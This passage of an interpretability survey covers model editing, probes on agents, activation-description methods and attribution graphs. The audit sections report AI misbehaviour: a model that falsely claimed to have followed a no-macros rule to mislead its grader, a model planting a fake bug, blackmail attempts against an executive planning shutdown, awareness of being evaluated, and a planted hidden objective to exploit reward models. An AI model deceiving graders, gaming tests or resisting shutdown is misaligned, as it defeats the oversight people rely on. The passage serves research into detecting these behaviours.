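The second requirement causes problems too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results on RippleEdits, a benchmark for such side effects. After edits, ordinary language models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families scored 41–65% on questions about other properties of the edited subject, which should have stayed the same. These scores include only edits that took hold, and the number of such edits varied widely between conditions, so the scores can't be used to rank models or methods fairly.

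Editing one fact can also change a model's answers about facts with no obvious connection to it. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give the example of an edit to a political fact that alters an answer about music. They applied five editing methods to three models and measured how much the probabilities of other answers changed. The probabilities changed more for facts whose activations at one middle layer resembled those of the edited fact, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.92. Someone editing a model could use this similarity to choose which facts to check first. The correlations don't show how many answers became wrong, since a probability can change a lot without changing the answer.

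Editing the network's goal could have similar side effects if the network uses the same weights for its goal and its knowledge. The grid planner stores the two separately.

### Testing a goal edit

Suppose a researcher claims to have moved the grid network's goal from the top-right corner to the bottom-right. To measure the intended effect, they should start the agent from many cells and count complete routes to the new corner. Random edits of the same size give a lower baseline. An upper baseline could come from a network trained on the new goal or, if the model takes instructions, from the unedited model given the new instruction. Perales Valdes and Garg gave the new instruction to an unedited robot, which completed the alternative task in 19 or 20 runs out of 20.

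Tests of an edit should also check for side effects, such as more bumps into walls, and for how the edit fails. When the robot didn't complete the new task, it completed the original one 89% of the time, which is much less worrying than dropping the bowl.

An edit to activations lasts only while someone keeps applying it, so persistence has to be tested separately. Zavattari and colleagues tried to make their change permanent by training a small set of additional weights, only in the layers where steering had worked. On Qwen2.5-3B, this targeted edit met all their criteria in five training runs. Ordinary training on the same corrections, tested in three runs, damaged behaviour they wanted to keep. On three other models, ordinary training did better, and the targeted edit failed in a different way each time. On a fifth model, the result depended on the random seed. They also wrote a rule in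 advance to predict where the targeted edit would work, then revised it, and both versions failed. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a permanent edit will work. Even a permanent edit might not survive further training, so researchers should train the edited network on something else and test its goal again.

Finally, the researcher has to test the edit on inputs not used to design it, including ones unlike the training data. In the maze network, for example, the edits worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner, so testing only those squares would have made the network's goal look much easier to change than it was.

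## Plans and values read inside language-model agents and released models

Maze solvers and chess networks are convenient to study because researchers know the rules and can check every answer. A language-model agent does a task by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action, often in settings where nobody knows the correct answers. Researchers have begun to read the internals of small open agents in simple environments, and Anthropic has read those of commercial models before their release.

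### Agents that rank actions correctly and choose badly

Men and colleagues, in *Unlocking the Future* (2024), and several other groups had looked for traces of future decisions inside language models. *Represented but Not Used* instead examines whether an agent represents how good its alternatives are. It studies three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, in two settings. In the first, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid. It sees only the four cells around it, but the prompt lists every cell seen so far as free or blocked. In the second, WebShop, the agent searches and clicks through a simulated online shop for up to 15 steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well its purchase matches the instructions.

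The agents often repeated the same actions without making progress. On the grid, the 7B model reached the goal on only 13% of maps, and in 81% of its runs it repeated a pair of actions, such as left, right, left, right.

A bad move doesn't show what went wrong, because a move into a dead end may be sensible if the agent has a false map. Arghal and colleagues therefore decode a map from the agent's activations and check whether its moves are good on that map. In *Represented but Not Used*, a false map was rarely the problem. Linear probes recovered all 25 cells correctly in 72–80% of cases, depending on the model, though this isn't surprising when the prompt contains the map.

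The more interesting probe estimated the value of each move from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. The researchers defined this value as

value of a move = −(shortest distance from the next cell to the goal),

and counted cells the agent hadn't seen as free. The probe also ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour, so it wasn't just measuring how many rows and columns away the goal was. For the shop, which has no such formula, the researchers let the agent continue 40 times from each product click and averaged the rewards. They then trained a probe to pick the better of two products.

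| Setting | Model | Agent and probe both right | Only the probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% |
| Shop | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% |

The reverse case, where only the agent was right, made up at most 1.8% of grid states and 8.3–12.7% of shop states. The paper calls this gap value-policy dissociation. It resembles the forgotten chess puzzles, where a network's middle layers favoured a winning move that its output didn't.

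This evidence is weaker than the evidence from chess, because the chess readings came from the network's own output stage, whereas these probes learned to rank actions from many labeled examples. They show that a simple formula can extract the ranking, but the agent may never have formed it. The definition of value may also make the gap look larger, because an agent that prefers cells it knows to be free would be marked wrong whenever the shortest possible route ran through unseen cells.

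### Pushing an agent towards the better action

Steering along the probe's direction had little effect on the agent's choices. It should have changed them if the agent chose its actions using the values the probe reads. Stronger steering did change them at some layers, but with no consistent pattern across the two settings.

They had more success with a direction learned from natural differences in value. On the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was blocked in one and free in the other. For each pair, they recorded the change in the decoded values, Δ*v*, and the change in the activations, Δ*h*. They then fitted a matrix *B* so that

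Δ*h* ≈ *B*Δ*v*.

To make the agent favour a different move, the researchers multiplied the desired change in values by *B* and added the result to the activations. In the shop, each pair consisted of two products on the same page. These edits shifted the agents' preferences more reliably, especially in later layers, and random directions of the same size did not consistently reproduce the pattern. The edits may affect more than value, because marking a cell as blocked can also change other things inside the model.

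The researchers then built a controller in which the probe picked an action during each run and the edit pushed the agent towards it. The 32B model's average shop reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452, and the other two models gained 0.03 to 0.04. On 100 test grids, successes rose from 14 to 30 for the 7B model, from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 for the 32B model. Some of the grid gains may have come from a rule outside the network, which replaced moves into known obstacles or off the edge with the highest-scoring valid move. The researchers compared these results with unsteered agents but not with agents steered in random directions.

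On the grid, a modular planner would make reading activations unnecessary. The probe learned to predict values based on shortest paths through the map in the prompt, and breadth-first search can compute those values exactly. The shop gives a better reason to read activations, because nobody can calculate the value of a click exactly. But the probe ranked about one in five pairs wrongly there, and training it took 40 trial runs per product.

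### Activations described in sentences

A probe answers only the question its builder thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method for Anthropic's models that doesn't need a question. It uses two more language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

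1. The researchers take the activations *h* at one token, from one layer of the original model.
2. The first copy receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations, giving *ĥ*.
4. Training rewards the pair for making the squared error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², small.

The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. The paper's pairs reached 0.6–0.8.

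This training does not require the description to be true or even readable, and the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which was told to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. When they tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French, the second copy could still rebuild the activations almost as well.

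The researchers tried the method with Claude Opus 4.6 on the carrot couplet from the original rabbit experiment. At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then had the second copy turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations worked about half the time. One successful line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", but others were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

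The description of the couplet also referred to earlier lines of verse that didn't exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false statements were common and that further training didn't make them rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

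The researchers could measure these errors only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. An overseer cares more about claims such as "the model is planning to mislead the user", and nobody knows how often those are false. The first copy is a full language model, so it could also infer something plausible that the activations don't contain.

### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, describes the Jacobian lens, a less computationally demanding method that reads a layer's activations as a list of single words. It improves on the logit lens from the chess study by first translating the activations into the form that the output stage takes as input.

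To build the translation for a layer, the researchers measure how a small change in its activations affects the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer).

The output stage then turns *Jh* into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that, in an average context, the activations would make the model more likely to say that word now or later. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the combinations of a few such word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

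This small part seems to matter a lot for silent reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that needed one unstated step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

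Swapping the spider took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't already contain some of "8". If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The steps of longer calculations also appear in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

The researchers also used a probe to find the direction for an unstated step, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the J-space fixed. So a probe can read a fact mostly from activations that the model barely uses for reasoning. That might explain why steering along the probe's direction did so little in the grid and shop agents, although neither paper tests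 this.

The lens can also pick up a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Sonnet 4.5 ended that line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, which suggests that, at least in this example, the model was preparing for the rhyme.

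Other computations bypass the J-space. In one test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question about it, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" only at the question's tokens. The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The information about the language was available for both tasks, but only the first depended on the part that the lens reads.

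### What the readings contributed before release

Anthropic used these methods in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. The most useful result concerned a fault in the training data. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote any of it. The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. Anyone with access to the data could check this conclusion without trusting the descriptions.

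In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the auditors concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

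A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview looks more like intent. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader, though the model never wrote this in its output. The Jacobian lens showed similar warning signs in Opus 4.6. In one coding session, the model failed to find a bug and decided to plant a fake one. "Panic" appeared in the readings as it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word suggesting deception.

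The auditors also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests as tests. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Only 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4%) met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure can also miss many cases. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, it found fewer cases than were evident from the model's written remarks, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

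An experiment with Sonnet 4.5 shows why such recognition matters. In the same kind of blackmail test, an assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it often wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the J-space directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, but the original score of zero had made it look safer than it was.

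Neither paper describes a case in which an internal reading determined whether Anthropic released a model. In these examples, the auditors mainly used the readings to find possible explanations, which they then tested in other ways where they could.

### Searching for a planted objective

Because an audit of a real model can't show what the auditors missed, Marks and colleagues in 2025 trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective and tested whether teams of auditors could find it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about a study that listed 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

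Bricken and colleagues later had automated agents do the search. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The first autoencoder may therefore have helped partly by retrieving incriminating documents, which auditors of a real model might not have.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test without training their tools on those documents. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents that could only talk to the model and read the descriptions sometimes succeeded. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then found a description of it as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they showed features for individual habits but not for the idea behind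 them.

This is encouraging, but the result depends on several choices:

- The copy that writes the descriptions started from the misaligned model itself, so it had already learned about the biases.
- Descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer could have missed the objective.
- The descriptions did not help agents find significantly more of the model's habits.
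- When agents could search the early training text alone, they found the invented study almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing.

The Jacobian lens also showed traces of the objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words as the model began to answer, even for "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a version without the objective. But the researchers knew which words to count, while an auditor would have to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "bot".

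The planted objective may also be unusually easy to put into words, because the model learned about it from documents that described it. A goal learned through trial and error might have no convenient name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related concern that a model might be unable to describe the trigger for a hidden behaviour even when other methods can detect it.

### Long plans in frontier agents

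None of these studies traces a long plan through a frontier agent. They identify a rhyme one line ahead, an unstated step in a calculation, or a suspicious word at the moment of a decision. To trace a plan for a day's programming, researchers would have to find the goal, the intended order of the steps and what would make the agent change course, then show that hundreds of later actions depended on them. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent's failures build up over many steps, and the computation behind them may be spread across components, positions and times.

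The available tools don't suit this job well. Describing every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read. The Jacobian lens needs little enough compute to run everywhere, but it produces an unstructured list. It might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, and a plan consists largely of such relations. Both methods also show what the activations contain but not how the model computed it. The lens's developers say they can't claim that every sophisticated plan would appear in the J-space, since a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it, as producing fluent Spanish does.

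A language model probably has to write out part of a long plan as text. It has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, so to reason for longer it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space directions in Sonnet 4.5, its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working. An overseer can read that working without special tools.

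But an agent could carry part of a plan forward without writing it down, because later tokens can draw on activations from earlier ones. What it writes can also be false, as when Mythos Preview wrote in its script that it had used no macros.

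## How much of a model's computation the methods explain

An overseer who relies on readings like these needs to know how much they miss. The researchers who built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku also measured what the graphs leave out.

### A graph that is exact on one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the "rabbit" experiment, which uses transcoders to imitate a model's feed-forward layers. The most direct test of the transcoders is to run the model with them in place of those layers. In an 18-layer research model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The researchers used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so easy tokens didn't raise this figure.

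Small errors in early layers grow in later ones, so to study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoders missed. If the real layer computes 5.0 for some number and the transcoder gives 4.2, an error node supplies the other 0.8. After these corrections, the substitute's activations and output match the original's exactly on that prompt, however much the transcoders missed. But an error node has no label and no inputs, so the graph doesn't explain where the 0.8 came from.

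The researchers also freeze attention by recording which earlier tokens each attention head copied information from in the original run and holding that pattern fixed. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, so every link in the graph has a definite strength. Because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to those tokens.

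The exact match therefore comes from the construction and isn't evidence that the substitute works like the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to an approximation of a curve that is right at one point and drifts away elsewhere. To measure the drift, they made the same changes to activations in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. So the graphs are useful for choosing which experiments to run, but least reliable for long chains of steps.

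### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging, over all nodes, the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes both as measures of sufficiency, or how fully the features together account for the computation.

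Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its own input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. Only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the influence on the output runs all the way from the tokens, so the replacement score is 0.4. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, which gives

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67.

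Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one example graph. They built it with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each contribute to every later layer. Ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each, scored almost the same on completeness for that prompt (0.78) but only 0.37 on replacement. Their graphs tend to have longer paths, and each step can add error. If features explained 80% of the input at each step, they would account for 64% of a two-step path and 41% of a four-step path.

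Pruning a graph to a readable size lowers the scores because removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, completeness fell as the researchers removed more nodes.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams that most readers see are even simpler. The researchers deliberately leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic, so they don't score these diagrams.

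A high score also doesn't show that the features' labels are right. Addition features should be easy to label, since the researchers could check each one on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Before doing so, they thought one feature was for totals ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be much harder to get right in less precise areas, such as the many kinds of refusal.

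The methods also explain more of the computation on some prompts than on others. In one case, Haiku refused a prompt that used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. They suggest that the transcoders did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. An overseer would often be most interested in prompts like this one.

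### The missing antonym step

Error nodes mark where something is missing, but frozen attention can hide a step without leaving any mark. Lindsey and colleagues give an example of this, which they describe as a kind of counterexample to their own method.

Haiku completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The graph of this computation contains features for antonyms, smallness and largeness, with a link from small to large. The antonym features must matter, because replacing them with synonym features made the model give a synonym instead. The same edit worked in English and Chinese, although the synonym features needed several times their natural strength. But the graph is missing the important interaction between "antonym" and "large". The antonym features seem to work by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, which the graph treats as fixed.

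The same gap could leave much of a plan unexplained. In the chess network, an attention head carried information from a future move back to the present one, and in Gemma-3-27B a few heads carried information about the rhyme to the line break. A graph with frozen attention could show that such a transfer happened, but not why the head attended to that square or that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, made part of the antonym step visible four months later. A head's attention score depends on the activations at two tokens, the one that is looking and the one it might look at. If researchers describe both sets of activations as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

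score = sum over pairs of (activity of the first feature × activity of the second × a weight for that pair) + terms for errors and constants.

For the French prompt, the pairs with large contributions included "opposite" features at the query token. Suppressing these features made "grand" less likely, and the model began to predict words such as "peu" and "faible", which are close in meaning to "petit".

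The method has its own gaps. Attention heads select among tokens, so a full explanation would also have to cover why a head didn't attend to other tokens, and researchers still have to search for that by hand. Error nodes are another gap. Kamath and colleagues showed that Haiku answered a multiple-choice question by attending to features for a correct answer, but they couldn't trace how the model knew that 1945 was correct because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

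### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but say the figure is hard to determine precisely. It depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying, so it doesn't measure how much of Haiku anyone understands. They chose their published examples from the successes, and say that even these explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

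The estimate dates from March 2025, before Kamath and colleagues added attention to the graphs, so the rate may now be higher. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method, in work presented by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the claim that cross-layer transcoders can find real structure, but reports hints that different substitutes may divide up the same mechanism differently.

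### Would another tool give the same reading?

A reading that describes the network should not depend much on arbitrary choices in the tool. One check is to apply the tool to an untrained network. The probes for Othello, chess positions and chess look-ahead all did much worse on untrained networks, which is good evidence that they detected something the trained networks had learned.

Sparse autoencoders do less well on a related check. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values. On several common evaluations, it scored close to a fully trained one. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that a tool has found the features the network uses. The result doesn't mean that networks contain no meaningful features, because the network was trained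 in both cases.

Different tools can also give different accounts of the same prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked their 18-layer model to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With ordinary transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With cross-layer transcoders, these collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one they also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the model really does this, the shorter graph misrepresents the model's computation.

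Features can also change with the size of the tool. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Someone searching for a single "during" or "deceive the user" feature might have to find dozens of narrower ones instead. Barez et al. and Shi et al. also list instability across random seeds as a known problem with sparse autoencoders, so retraining the same tool may produce a different set of features.

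A transcoder is fitted to one version of a model, so it may not match the model after further training. Researchers can measure its reconstruction error on the next version, but a low error wouldn't show that every label is still correct. Readings may also become less reliable if developers train models against them.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, question how plain-language descriptions of activations are tested. A description scores well if a second model can rebuild the activations from it. They argue that a high score shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activations, not that it is true.

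A false description could pass if it changed consistently with the activations. Suppose a network's activations differ depending on whether its goal is in the top or the bottom corner, and the describing model always writes "the agent is looking for food" for the top corner and "the agent is afraid of water" for the bottom. The rebuilding model can learn which sentence goes with which activations and restore them perfectly, though both sentences are false. Paraphrasing the sentences, one of the checks Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, wouldn't expose the problem, because a paraphrase would still mention food or water.

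Šekrst and Geld apply the point to the finding that Opus 4.6 recognised tests. They accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, since several experiments changed the measure as expected. But the state might represent artificial-looking prompts or a familiar format rather than a belief about being tested. That seems right, and it matters when someone quotes a description as a report of what a model believes, though less when the description leads to something people can check independently, as it did with the mismatched training examples.

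Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change an activation and observe the original model's output, because these don't rely on the explanation being right. They note that these tests are also limited, since the features researchers change still come from the transcoder.

### Full or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these gaps. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that progress in interpretability was urgent because AI systems were quickly becoming more powerful. A month later Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably detect deception but could be one safeguard among several. Late that year Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a pragmatic programme that judges methods by how well they help with particular safety problems. At about the same time, Leo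 Gao of OpenAI defended full understanding as a goal.

Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations in the field. The pragmatic approach has the better practical record so far. The auditors of Opus 4.6 found a fault in its training data without a complete account of the model, and researchers recovered most of the forgotten chess puzzles without knowing how the network implements its preference for safe moves.

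A partial account of a model's computation gives little reason to believe that the model will behave as predicted on unfamiliar inputs or that it has no other goal, and the case for full understanding depends on both claims. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Šekrst and Geld worry in particular that a regulator might treat the absence of a worrying description as proof that a model is safe.

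Much of the dispute is therefore about which claims people want to make. Partial methods are good enough for finding faults if they are right often enough to justify checking their suggestions. Fully understanding large models may be impossible. People would then have to give up claims that require full understanding or support them in another way, such as by training sparser models or building the planner from separate parts.

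### Finding one plan and ruling out another

If auditors find a plan inside an agent and confirm it by editing, the parts of the network they haven't explained don't undo that discovery. If they find nothing, the result is only as good as their coverage. Suppose one agent in ten has a hidden plan, and a method reveals such plans a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. When it finds nothing, the chance that the agent has a hidden plan falls from 10% to

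0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%.

A method that revealed 95% of hidden plans would reduce the chance to about 0.6%. Nobody has measured these detection rates for real agents, and the share of prompts with a satisfying graph, about a quarter, isn't a detection rate. But Lindsey and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own method, saying that its failure to find a problem would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

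Someone who wants to use a trained network in place of a modular planner needs this second kind of result. It may be hard to get, because outputs normally seem to have multiple causes. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways on almost every prompt they studied. Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first computing "Texas" and then "Austin", but its graph also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

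They found something similar in the version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But other pathways, from general recipe features, contributed more. An auditor who stopped looking after finding the hidden objective would have missed this stronger cause.

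Even if an explanation accurately reproduces a model's output, that output may have other causes. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) find in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the model's top predictions for the next token. An explanation of that part could therefore seem complete while leaving most of the network unexplained.

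A stricter test removes the same components from the proposed circuit and from the whole model, then compares the results. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the formula that Wang and colleagues used for this:

incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|,

where *F* measures performance, *C* is the circuit, *M* is the whole model and *K* is any set of components in the circuit. Suppose the grid network has a planner and a separate habit of going up, and either is enough to make it go up from S. A circuit containing only the planner scores 1, as does the whole network, so the account looks perfect. If researchers then remove the planner from both, the circuit scores 0 while the network still scores 1. The difference reveals a second cause, even though nobody has located it.

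Choosing what to remove is hard because a circuit with 20 components has more than a million possible sets *K*. The type of experiment also matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines two types to find circuits that are both faithful and complete. One damages a component in a normal run, and the other restores it in a damaged run. In the grid example, damaging the planner alone changes nothing, because the habit still produces "up". Restoring either one in a run where both are damaged brings "up" back, which shows that each is sufficient. If the network needed both, only the damaging experiment would reveal the role of each one.

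Even a perfect result would apply only to the inputs researchers had tested. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature's absence can be important. For example, when Haiku recognises a name, other features suppress its features for being unable to answer a question. A second goal suppressed in every test would likewise be missing from all the graphs. To find it, researchers would need an input that activates it, or some idea of which of the millions of inactive features to examine.

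## Systems built with a separate planner or world model

So far, the alternative to a trained network has mostly been a small grid planner. Modular systems that handle camera images or ordinary language usually contain trained parts, which may make them much harder to read and edit than a grid planner.

### A world model with replaceable rules

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to the grid planner's ideal with pictures as input. The system is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with written logic. The network turns a picture of a grid into a list of facts, such as which cells contain the agent, a wall or lava. Written rules then predict what each move will do. Under one rule, for example, an agent in column 2 that moves right will be in column 3 at the next step unless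 a wall is there. The goal is also a written formula, "the agent is eventually at the goal". To plan, the system reads the first picture and adjusts 128 candidate plans to make the formula as true as possible according to the rules. It then carries out the best plan without reading any more pictures.

The larger of the two games has a 9 by 15 grid divided into two rooms. The agent has to step on a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the other room. The system solved 96.3% of test levels. The researchers then changed how the door works. Once the agent has pressed the button, the new door opens and closes on alternate steps and crushes an agent standing in the doorway. The researchers replaced the transition rules without changing the network, and the system solved 94.9% of levels.

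They compared it with LeWorldModel, a purely neural world model that LeCun helped develop, which solved 7.2% of levels with the new door. The gap is weak evidence about planning skill, because LeWorldModel was given no information about the change. But LeWorldModel also had no place where engineers could write the new rule, so they would have to train it on examples of the door.

Andreoni and colleagues say people could redirect their system just as easily by replacing the goal formula, as long as the new task uses the same concepts. The design makes this plausible, but every planning test used the same formula. A goal involving a new kind of object would require retraining the network to recognise it. The setting was also favourable, with only six concepts, no chance events, nothing hidden from view, and a complete set of correct rules.

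### Names that training can get wrong

The written rules are useful only if the network's facts represent what they are named for. The training data didn't include any positions. Each recorded game had only three labels, which recorded whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. The network had to infer the rest by producing facts that obeyed the rules.

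Under one rule, if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, the cell to its right is a wall. A network can satisfy this rule by never reporting an agent anywhere, because the "if" part is then never true. The researchers prevented this by stopping training from adjusting the facts in the "if" part. They also added a term that keeps the network from becoming certain too early. The table shows how well the facts matched the true state in the two-room game. It uses the same F1 measure as the Othello experiments, with 1 as a perfect score.

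| System | Current picture | After 40 imagined moves |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosymbolic, both safeguards | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neurosymbolic, "if" parts adjustable | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Neurosymbolic, early certainty allowed | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| LeWorldModel with a probe, one memory slot per cell | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LeWorldModel with a probe, original memory | 0.90 | 0.34 |

All three neurosymbolic versions had an output named "agent", but only the first reliably placed the agent in the right cell. McDermott's warning about hopeful names therefore applies to modern modular systems too. In the smaller game, seven of the ten runs without the second safeguard still satisfied the rules, and in all seven the outputs matched their names. An engineer could have used the training error to reject the other three. With fewer rules, however, a network might satisfy them all while getting the facts wrong, a risk that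 Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge.

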